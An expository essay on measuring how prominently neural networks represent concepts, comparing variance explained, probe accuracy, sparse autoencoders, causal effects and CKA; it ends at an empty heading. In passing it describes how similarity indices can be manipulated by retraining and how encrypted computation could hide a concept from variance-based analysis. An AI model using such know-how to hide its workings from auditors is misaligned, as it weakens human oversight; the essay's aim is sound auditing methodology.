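# Measuring how prominently a neural network represents a concept

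## What it could mean for a model to represent a concept prominently

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and training sets the numbers that govern those steps. A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Researchers who look inside a language model often find patterns of numbers that track concepts such as "French" or "false", even though nobody programmed those concepts in. They then report that the model represents one concept strongly and another weakly. We can call this strength the concept's prominence. Researchers have several measures of prominence, and these can rank the same two concepts in opposite orders. This is a problem for anyone auditing a model, which means searching it for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing beforehand what to look for.

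### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often a few thousand long. This list is called an activation and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) divides the network at a chosen layer into the earlier layers, which turn the input into the activation, and the later layers, which turn the activation into an output. Some measures of prominence concern only the activation that the earlier layers produce, while others concern how the later layers use it.

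A concept, which many papers call a "feature", is any property of the input or of the model's own state that somebody can label, such as "this sentence is in French" or "this statement is true". Researchers usually assume that each concept has its own direction in activation space, a line along which the concept's value varies. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states a simple version, in which every concept has a vector and the activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts the network is encoding. An early hint came from word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" roughly matched the step from "woman" to "man".

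Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also collected exceptions to the hypothesis. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which does not fit on a line. The hypothesis also combines several claims, and a concept could satisfy one but not another. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can read concepts off the activations, pushing activations along certain directions steers the output, and activations are additive mixtures of those directions.

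### Four questions in one word

Someone who calls a concept prominent may have any of four questions in mind, and each has its own measure.

- How much of the model's activity does the concept account for? The measure is variance explained, the share of the total variation in activations that one can predict from the concept's value.
- How easily can one read the concept off? The measure is linear probe accuracy: researchers train a linear classifier, the probe, to predict the concept's label from activations, and count how often it is right on new examples.
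- Does the concept turn up when nobody looks for it? The measure is recovery by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary; recovery is the degree to which one of those units, or a few, match the concept.
- How much does the output depend on the concept? The measure is causal effect size: researchers remove the concept's direction from the activations (ablation) or add a multiple of it (steering), and record how far the output moves.

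Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations and returns a similarity between 0 and 1. It doesn't score individual concepts, though people use it to draw conclusions about what two networks have in common.

The literature does not use separate terms for these questions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use variance explained to quantify the "strength" of a feature. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses "representational strength" to mean probe accuracy, so the two papers' results for strength are not directly comparable.

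The difference matters because these measures often disagree. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode relations such as which broader category a word belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, a linear method often recovered the relation reasonably well, but the directions it found only weakly affected which words the model predicted.

### What a measure needs before it yields a number

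Applying any of these measures to a model and a concept requires first choosing a dataset, a layer and token position, a labelling and a baseline. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that the claim that a concept is represented linearly has no definite meaning until one specifies the model, the location, the concept and the data.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows how many choices go into finding a single direction. To find the axis that separates two languages, the method runs calibration sentences through the model and keeps the activation at the last token of each. For each layer separately, it subtracts the average activation, finds the 150 directions along which the activations vary most, and picks the one on which the two languages lie furthest apart relative to their spread. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*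 instead averages over all the tokens. Either choice can be valid, but averaging could make a concept look weak if the model settles it only at the end of a sentence.

The choice of layer matters at least as much. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and refusal worked best at layer 15. Language seems to behave differently. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) found that the variation due to language concentrates in the final layers. Comparing a trait with a language at one fixed layer may therefore bias the result.

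The choice of labels can change how well probes recover a concept from the same model. Lee and colleagues describe how other researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small model, on move records of the board game Othello, then tested whether linear probes could recover the board from its activations. With the labels "white stone" and "black stone", the probes reached only 62–75% accuracy. With "my stone" and "your stone", they reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model tracks the board from the point of view of the player about to move, which the color labels don't take into account.

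A measurement of prominence also needs a baseline. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels and measure the gap between the two scores, a check described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares its language directions both with random directions and with the directions of greatest variation, found without labels. The second comparison is more demanding, because an apparent language effect may come merely from altering directions with high variation. An untrained network is another useful baseline. Lampinen and colleagues could decode an easy concept from a network with random weights with at least 98% accuracy.

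To illustrate how the choice of dataset matters, consider two concepts that any reader can spot in a product review, its language and whether it is sarcastic. Suppose that switching a review from English to Chinese moves a model's activation by 10 units, and switching it from sincere to sarcastic moves it by 2 units in a perpendicular direction. A concept that splits a dataset into equal halves contributes a variance of one quarter of the squared distance it moves the activation. If half the reviews are in Chinese and half the reviews in each language are sarcastic, language contributes 25 and sarcasm 1, so language accounts for 96% of the variance the two produce together.

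If we remove the Chinese reviews, language no longer varies, so it contributes nothing and sarcasm's share rises to 100%. This reverses the answer to which concept the model represents more prominently, even though the model hasn't changed. Using realistic text doesn't solve the problem alone. If only one review in a hundred is sarcastic, sarcasm's contribution falls from 1 to about 0.04, so a rare concept appears faint however distinctly the model marks it when it occurs.

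The same change affects each of the other measures differently. Researchers cannot train a language probe on reviews that are all in English. But the model still has the language direction, and adding it to the activation for an English review might make the model switch to Chinese.

Real datasets resemble both extremes of this example. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* used texts in different languages, and a classifier could identify the language from the single direction of greatest variation with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. *Emo-H2A* (2026) built 200 triplets in which the same cheerful remark, word for word, is sarcastic after bad news and sincere after good news. In a small model, the method's pleasantness reading for the remark's positive keyword dropped by 0.22 on average when the remark was sarcastic. Language would explain none of the variation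 in an all-English collection of such triplets.

Even this careful design leaves the label ambiguous. The sarcastic and sincere versions differ in the news as well as in the sarcasm, so the drop could partly reflect the bad news. The third member of each triplet follows the bad news with a plainly negative remark. Comparing it with the sarcastic version holds the news fixed, but then the wording of the remark differs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises the general concern that a direction estimated from limited contrasting examples may also capture other factors that happen to occur with the concept.

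### Does a representation have to be used?

So far "represents" has meant little more than "varies with", but many philosophers want more. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that a tree's rings carry information about its age, but no system uses that information. In a talk, *What are representations for?*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) similarly separates patterns of activity that vary with something of interest from states that play a role, such as carrying information for a user. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, cite Cao for a two-part pragmatic test. The expected content must be reliably decodable from a pattern, and intervening on the pattern must change the system's behaviour in the expected way.

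Harding turns this kind of condition into an experimental procedure. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This can explain the error only if the activations carry information about parts of speech, the rest of the model uses that information for the task, and the activations can misrepresent a part of speech. Harding calls these criteria Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and offers them as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

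Information holds if one can train a probe whose error on unseen inputs falls below some threshold. Use is harder to test. One alters the activation so that every successful probe that plausibly reads the property as the model does gives a less certain prediction, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse at its task. Harding gives two reasons why this is difficult. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so the probes are stand-ins for that process. One activation also carries many properties, so an attempt to erase whether a noun is singular may damage the model's record of the sentence's grammar. The list of criteria is also disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close relatives of Information and Use but treats Misrepresentation as unnecessary.

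Lampinen and colleagues (2024) define a feature representation as the part of the activation that is predictable from the feature's value. They explicitly do not require this part to affect behaviour, because they wanted to follow representations throughout training without running a causal test at every step. They did run causal tests in some cases.

Under the thin definition, their untrained network already represents the easy concept, even though its weights are random and it performs no task to which the information could contribute. It fails Harding's criteria for that last reason. The thin definition is therefore too generous as an account of what explains behaviour, but it is still the better starting point for comparing measures. If the definition required use, the statement "the model represents this concept strongly but hardly uses it" would nearly contradict itself, and that is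 exactly the sort of finding that needs investigating.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts notions of representation into three levels without choosing between them: representations as information, as usable, and as used. The retina shows why the middle level is needed. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before a simple decoder could extract it. On this scheme, probe accuracy belongs with usability and causal effect size with use. Variance explained and recovery by a sparse autoencoder have no obvious level, because a theory of representation gives little reason to care how much of the variance in a model's activations a concept explains, or whether an unguided search would find it.

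### Why degrees are harder than a yes or no

Harding's test for Information gives a yes-or-no answer. So does the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, under which a concept counts as linearly represented if a linear readout's error stays within a tolerance. Two researchers can agree that a model represents French even if they use different probes and thresholds. But to say that it represents French more prominently than sarcasm, they need a scale on which they can compare the two concepts.

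The amount of information is an obvious but poor measure of prominence. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most one bit, while a choice among eight equally common languages can carry three, so a comparison in bits would be biased towards language before the model was examined. Information also cannot distinguish two concepts by prominence once a probe can read both perfectly, yet Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that computes two concepts flawlessly while one explains over 50% of the variance and the other about 5%.

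A different problem with causal effect is that the result of pushing along a direction depends on the text the model is reading. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found this in a study of 50 concepts in four families of language model. In an unfavourable context, the push can even suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Any single figure is therefore an average over contexts, and so again depends on the choice of dataset.

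One could try to put two measures on a common scale. *Language Unalignability* (2026) rescales probe accuracy above chance and intervention effect so that each runs from 0 to 1, then subtracts the second from the first. A large positive result is meant to flag concepts that a probe can read from the model but that have little or no effect on its behavior. This is a reasonable use of the difference, but its size is hard to interpret, because a concept with a perfect probe score and an effect of 0.5 gets the same result, 0.5, as one with a probe score of 0.5 and no effect. The subtraction also gives readability and influence equal weight, which nothing about the model justifies. The right weights depend on what the person measuring wants to do with the result.

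## Variance explained: how much of the activity a concept accounts for

Variance explained was easy to calculate in the product-review example, because language and sarcasm were the only sources of variation. Real activations vary for thousands of reasons, so researchers estimate a concept's share of the variance with a regression.

### From a concept's value to a percentage

Lampinen and colleagues run many inputs through a network, record the activation each one produces at a chosen layer, and subtract the average activation. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from the concept's value. For a yes-or-no concept, the best prediction is the average activation of all inputs with the same value. The squared distance between the predicted and actual activations, averaged over inputs, is the residual variance, which the concept leaves unexplained. Dividing this by the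 total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the variance explained:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ(I) − W f(I)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

Here φ(I) is the activation for input I and f(I) is the concept's value, both with their averages subtracted, and W holds the regression weights. R² is 0 if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, and 1 if all inputs with the same value produce identical activations. Lampinen and colleagues fit W on one set of inputs and compute R² on another, so that chance patterns don't inflate the score. A regression that generalises badly can therefore score below zero.

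If a yes-or-no concept is present in a fraction p of the inputs, it explains a variance of p(1 − p)d², where d is the length of the mean difference. When p is one half, this is d²/4, as in the product-review example.

A concept can explain almost none of the variance in an activation and still be readable from it without error. Suppose an activation consists of 1,000 numbers. One is +1 when the concept is present, which happens for half the inputs, and −1 when it is absent. The other 999 vary at random, each with a variance of 1. The concept can be read from the first number alone, but it explains only 0.1% of the total variance. A linear probe can ignore the 999 irrelevant numbers because it predicts the concept from the activation rather than the reverse, while variance explained includes all of them in its denominator.

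### Principal components and overlapping concepts

Principal component analysis (PCA) divides up the same total variance without using labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the components' shares of the variance add up to 100%. A component does not necessarily match a concept. For example, if two independent concepts contribute equal variance, PCA may return two mixtures of them.

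However, the first component limits how much variance a yes-or-no concept can explain. Such a concept shifts the average activation along a single line, so it can't explain more variance than the activations have along that line, and no line has more than the first component. This limit varies widely between layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the first component held about 93% of the variance at layer 4 but only 6% after the final normalization step. In untrained copies, it held 4–5% throughout most of the network. At layer 4, a concept whose direction is perpendicular to that component can explain at most 7% of the variance, however much the model relies on it.

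A concept can explain variance just because it correlates with another concept that the network represents. Suppose a network's activations depend on whether a review is negative but not on whether it mentions a refund. If each label applies to half the reviews and the two labels agree on 90% of them, their correlation is 0.8. The refund label will then explain 64% as much variance as the negativity label does, even though the network doesn't encode refunds separately. Adding the two shares would count the same variance twice.

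Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and avoid it by making the concepts in their datasets statistically independent. Researchers who study ordinary text can rarely do that. They can instead regress the activity on both concepts and record how far R² falls when they leave one out. The drop measures the variance that only the omitted concept explains, so neither concept is credited with the variance they share.

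### An easy concept and a hard one

The clearest evidence that variance explained can mislead comes from networks trained on tasks that researchers designed. Lampinen and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on rows of random bits. One output gave an easy concept, the value of a single input bit. The other gave a hard concept, the sum of four other bits modulo 2, which is 1 when an odd number of the four are ones. This concept is hard because flipping any one of the four bits flips the answer, so no single bit is informative by itself. The remaining bits were noise.

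The network learned to report both concepts perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then examined its last hidden layer, where both concepts have the same role, each determining one output through a single linear step. The easy concept accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for around 5%.

In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy bit to four input positions so that both concepts drew on the same number of inputs, which means input count does not explain the gap between them. When they supplied only one copy, the gap shrank slightly but the pattern stayed the same.

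The share also changed when performance did not. The network reached perfect accuracy on the easy concept almost at once, but the variance due to that concept kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard concept. Someone tracking variance explained might wrongly conclude that the network was still learning the easy concept.

A plot of this network's first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy concept, and hardly any trace of the hard one. Summarising the network by its top components would therefore miss half of what it does. In networks trained with one easy concept, the hard concept appeared on the third component. Each additional easy concept moved it one component later, so with four easy concepts it did not appear until the sixth.

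Lampinen and colleagues also tested the network after removing all but its top components. With two components left, its accuracy on the easy concept was perfect. Its accuracy on the hard concept stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Deleting the top components instead reduced accuracy on the easy concept first.

The hard concept, which had the lower variance, was also easier to change. The researchers added or subtracted multiples of each concept's mean difference. With a large enough push, they could flip the network's answer about either concept for every test input without altering its answers about the other. The hard concept needed a much smaller push because its two groups of activations lie much closer together. For two balanced concepts, a tenfold difference in variance means that one mean difference is about 3.2 times as long as the other. An auditor who ranked the concepts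 by the effect of a fixed-size push would therefore put the hard one first, reversing the ranking by variance.

### Why the easy concept dominates

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy concept dominates only because the network learns it first. They trained some networks on the hard concept alone until the networks had mastered it, then added the easy concept. The gap narrowed, but the easy concept still overtook the hard one, so learning order explains only part of the difference.

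Their other explanation is that networks can compute the same nonlinear concept through different intermediate results. For example, to compute "exactly one of X and Y is true", one network might compute "at least one is true" and "both are true", and answer yes when only the first holds. Another might compute "X without Y" and "Y without X", and answer yes when either holds. The first network's intermediate results don't show which of X and Y is true when only one is, and the second's don't distinguish "both" from "neither", so no transformation can fully convert one set into the other. By contrast, all the natural ways of encoding a concept that just copies an input bit are linearly equivalent.

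A regression on the final yes-or-no answer doesn't count these intermediate results toward the hard concept's share of the activity. The researchers therefore ran another regression with a separate label for each possible pattern of the hard concept's input bits (16 patterns for four bits). Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of those labels, so this regression captures every intermediate result that depends only on those bits. When the network had learned both concepts together, a large gap between them remained. When it had learned the hard concept first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard concept accounted for slightly more of the activity than the other concept.

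This supports the explanation, but the regression on all patterns can overstate how much variance the hard concept accounts for, because it counts any trace of the four input bits, including traces the network never uses to compute the answer. Even in untrained networks, these patterns explained more variance than the easy concept did. The experiment therefore shows that information about the hard concept's inputs can account for as much variance as the easy concept, but not that all of this variance comes from the computation. The correction also requires knowing in advance which inputs a concept depends on, which nobody knows for most concepts in a language model.

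### Prevalence, position and architecture

A concept's share of the variance depends on how often it appears in the training data, as well as on its difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard concepts. One easy and one hard concept each appeared in 50% of the data, and the other two each appeared in 10%. The networks again learned all four perfectly, but the rare concepts explained less variance than equally difficult common ones. The researchers suggest that networks learn common concepts earlier because those concepts receive more training updates.

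Rarity alone accounts for some of this gap, because it lowers a concept's share of the variance, as it did for sarcasm in the product reviews. Each concept was as common in the test data as in the training data, so the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance even if the two mean differences were equally long. To show that training had weakened the rare concept's encoding, one would have to compare the lengths of the mean differences directly, or measure R² on a test set where both concepts are equally common.

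The researchers also studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An encoder read a sequence, and a decoder reported several concepts one after another. In the decoder's last layer, concepts reported earlier generally explained more variance. The number of possible answers also mattered. In networks that answered questions about English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. Each possible answer needs its own output, so a concept with many values may need to account for more of the activity near the output, regardless of its importance.

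The ranking of concepts by variance explained can even reverse within one network. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to classify strings of nested brackets. The maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but near the output the simplest concept, the type of the first bracket, explained the most.

Networks don't always favor the easiest concept. In image networks that classified the color, texture and shape of a single object, ordinary convolutional networks favored color, which can be read from a single pixel. ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, strongly favored shape. They also learned color first and shape last, so learning order can't explain this result. The researchers tentatively suggest that shortcuts may favor concepts spread over a larger area of the image. When they reduced the task to yes-or-no labels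 and added other objects to the images, the ResNets switched to favoring color and texture.

The training method can also reverse the ranking. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and an optimizer is the rule for updating the network's weights. Without dropout, the easy concept explained much more variance than the hard one with every optimizer tested. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimizer, the hard concept explained slightly more variance in multilayer perceptrons, but only at the very end of training. Transformers trained on more complex tasks didn't show this reversal.

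Newer optimizers may also change how much variance a concept accounts for. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon spreads activations over more directions than Adam does, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learns rare classes more evenly. Neither result measures the variance of individual concepts, but both are reasons to be careful when comparing R² between models trained differently.

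### Whether "bias" is the right word

Lampinen and colleagues call these patterns representation biases. A bias is a departure from a standard, and the implicit standard here is that two concepts with equivalent roles should explain equal shares of the variance. It isn't obvious why they should, since a network can compute an output as accurately from a concept that explains 5% of the variance as from one that explains 50%.

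A concept's share of the variance can also affect how much later training relies on it. In one experiment, researchers trained new classifiers on the finished network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard concepts predicted equally well. When both concepts were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues concede that the patterns reflect real differences between the concepts, but reply that common analyses still lead researchers to biased conclusions about what a system computes. This defence is right, but it moves the bias from the network to the researcher's interpretation. R² correctly measures how much of the activity varies with a concept, and researchers go wrong when they use it to rank what the network computes or depends on.

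Ignoring variance altogether would not fix the mistake. In the easy-and-hard network, only two of the last hidden layer's 64 dimensions can affect the two outputs, so a measure that weighted all directions equally would give most of its weight to directions that don't affect behaviour.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that, in principle, a system's output can depend completely on a concept that explains almost none of the variance in its activity. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result with the key gives the same answer as doing the calculations on the original data. A system built this way could use the concept "this statement is true" at every step. But if the encryption were secure, the average encrypted pattern for true statements would be practically indistinguishable from the average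 for false ones, so the concept would explain almost no variance.

The encryption example shows that a system can, in principle, use a concept that doesn't account for a visible share of its activity. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such systems. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that a similar pressure for efficiency may push learning systems towards simpler formats. How often trained networks come close to this extreme is an empirical question.

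### Variance in language models

The easy-and-hard experiment is difficult to repeat in a large language model, because nobody has a list of the concepts it computes or knows which of them have equivalent roles. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to small transformers of about 2 million parameters, trained on invented facts about people, such as birthplaces, expressed in two synthetic languages. Every model could recall facts in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

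The models that failed had kept separate activations for the same fact in each language. This was more likely when the language was easy to recognise and when it helped to predict the answer, as when one language mentions certain cities more often. Blum and colleagues measured the separation by the angles between activations, so their result doesn't show what percentage of the variance language accounts for. It does extend the earlier finding by linking the dominance of language to a failure to transfer knowledge, whereas the dominance of the easy concept in the multilayer perceptron did not harm the task.

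*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) tests the assumption that high-variance directions are the important ones, using six full-sized language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but without labelled concepts. In the final layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, two directions accounted for 90% of the variance. On a sample passage, removing the variation along both did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which together accounted for 99% of it, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) from 29 to 269.

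Quemy also pushed GPT-2's activations by the same distance in different directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions moved them by 0.12 on average, on a standard scale of divergence, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions chosen for their influence on the output. Unlike the removal test, this comparison is somewhat unfair to the high-variance directions, because activations already vary widely along them and a push of fixed length is small relative to that variation.

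GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and the Qwen models, variance was much more evenly spread, and selecting directions by variance worked about as well as selecting them by their effect on the output. In the Qwen models, the concentration appeared in a middle layer instead. Quemy attributes the location to architecture, but architecture can't fully explain it, because Pythia-70m showed no such concentration at any layer Quemy tested, while the larger Pythia-160M has the component described above, which accounts for 93% of the variance. An auditor therefore can't tell from the model family alone whether variance will be a useful guide.

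Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports a similar failure in GPT-2. Keeping only eight components in the middle of the network, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance equals its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. This is a sensible first guess, but it would not explain the failure if, as Salfati also reports, sensitivity is roughly uniform across directions. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, and keeping the top components should have worked. Quemy's fifty-fold difference between directions also suggests that sensitivity is far from uniform.

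These tests keep or remove many directions at once, so they can't show which concepts lie in the low-variance remainder. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring individual concepts. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers found, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to say that word now or later. They then split the activation pattern for a concept, such as a particular sport, into a part built from 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for 6–7% of the pattern's variance.

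The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped in the pattern for a different item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the word part, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainder. In a separate test, removing the ten most active word directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to near zero, but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

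"Variance" here means the share of a pattern that the word directions can rebuild, rather than the share that a concept's label predicts, as in R². The researchers scaled the two parts to the same size before swapping them, so the experiment compares their directions, not their effects at natural strength. They also chose the word directions for their influence on the model's output, so some success at naming is unsurprising. That choice less easily explains the loss of two-step reasoning, because the researchers removed only directions for words the model was not about to output.

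## CKA and the dispute over comparing representations

Variance explained compares concepts within one network. Researchers also compare whole networks, for example to learn whether two language models trained on different data represent the same things. They usually use a similarity index, and the most popular is CKA. CKA doesn't score individual concepts, but high-variance concepts affect its result far more than low-variance ones.

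### From pairs of inputs to one number

Units in one network have no counterparts in another, so subtracting one network's activations from the other's isn't meaningful. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by first comparing inputs within each network. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, measures the distance between each pair of inputs in each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. The correlation is high if inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

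Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare neural networks, follows the same plan with dot products instead of distances. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, one computes

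CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one network times their dot product in the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of principal components, which makes the weighting visible:

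CKA(X, Y) = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the first network's component i, μⱼ is the variance of the second network's component j, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between these components across inputs. A match between two components therefore counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

Suppose two networks each encode two independent concepts in perpendicular directions. Both encode the language of a text, with a variance of 9. One also encodes sarcasm and the other encodes whether the text mentions a refund, each with a variance of 0.09. Only language contributes to CKA's numerator, which is 9 × 9 = 81. The denominator is 81 + 0.0081, so CKA is about 0.9999, even though their second concepts are different. If the networks instead shared the low-variance concept and differed on the high-variance one, CKA would be about 0.0001.

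The faint concept has 1% of the strong one's variance but only 0.01% of its weight. Even a tenfold difference in variance, like the one between the easy and hard concepts in the previous section, is enough to hide a complete disagreement about the hard concept. Two networks that shared only the easy concept would still score 100/101, or about 0.99.

### Which differences an index should ignore

Rotating a network's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along a single direction changes it. An older index, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is unaffected by all three. In the example above, the average squared correlation from CCA is 0.5, because one of the two concepts matches perfectly and the other not at all.

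There is a reasonable argument for ignoring stretching when comparing representations. The next layer can undo it by adjusting its weights, so it needn't affect what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues have two replies. First, an index that ignores every invertible linear transformation generally gives the same score to all layers with at least as many units as the dataset has inputs. Second, scale seems to carry information, because training is sensitive to it and networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components.

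They tested the indices on ten image networks with the same architecture but different starting weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and several versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. Linear CKA had no such advantage on transformers, where every index did reasonably well and one version of CCA slightly outperformed it.

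This is good evidence that CKA can identify corresponding layers, but two layers can correspond without representing every concept in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights were similar mainly along their high-variance directions. In the last hidden layer, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

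### Deleting most of a representation

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a representation they could remove before a similarity index detected the loss. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

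CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, detected the change when about 85% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA detected it when about 55% were gone and accuracy was 75%.

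The weighted CCA failed the opposite test. In two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, it rated the seventh layer of one as further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own model. Ding and colleagues concluded that Procrustes distance offered the best balance. They also found that no index did better than chance on one set of comparisons, which was based on how models performed on unfamiliar data.

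CKA's insensitivity follows from its formula. When some components are deleted, the CKA between the original and what remains is the square root of the share of Σ λᵢ² that survives. In Pythia-160M's fourth layer, where one component holds about 93% of the variance, deleting every other component would still leave a CKA of at least 0.997. *Geometric Stability* (2026) found that deleting only the largest component of artificial activations, which held roughly 60% of the variance, lowered CKA from 1.000 to 0.273. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the original test on an image network and found that even more of the components, 99%, had to be deleted before CKA registered the change.

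Probe accuracy is arguably a poor measure of what a network does. This BERT model was not trained to judge sentiment, so the deleted components may have held information the model never used. The experiment shows that CKA can fail to reflect a large loss of information that a probe can read. Showing that CKA also fails to reflect what the network does requires changing CKA while measuring the network's output.

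### Moving a few points

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) first considered a copy of a set of activations in which some points are moved a long way in one direction. They proved that as these points move further, the CKA between the original and the copy falls towards a limit that can be very small, even if only one point moves. With 10,000 inputs spread over an effective 100 dimensions, moving one typical point far enough would lower CKA to about 0.001.

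Moving some of a layer's activations has no effect on the next layer if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. In an image network, Davari and colleagues moved the activations for all the images of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell close to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy.

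They then retrained a network to produce any pattern of CKA values they chose between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look as similar as possible, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They also made the grid of CKA values form a picture of a Christmas tree. In one of the retrained networks, training had pushed part of a single class away from the other images, much as in the proof, although they had not specified that method.

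Davari and colleagues say that these transformations may never arise in many applications, and that their aim is not to discredit earlier work. They advise the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet.

The problem also occurs naturally. In very deep or wide image networks, CKA is often close to 1 across a long run of consecutive layers, called a block. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different starting weights. Excluding the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three networks tested, and in one of them excluding 1% was enough.

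When one component accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two components. The high scores in these blocks therefore reflected little more than the layers' similar encoding of background color. This case is less extreme than the artificial examples but more worrying, because the researchers did nothing to cause it.

### Too few inputs

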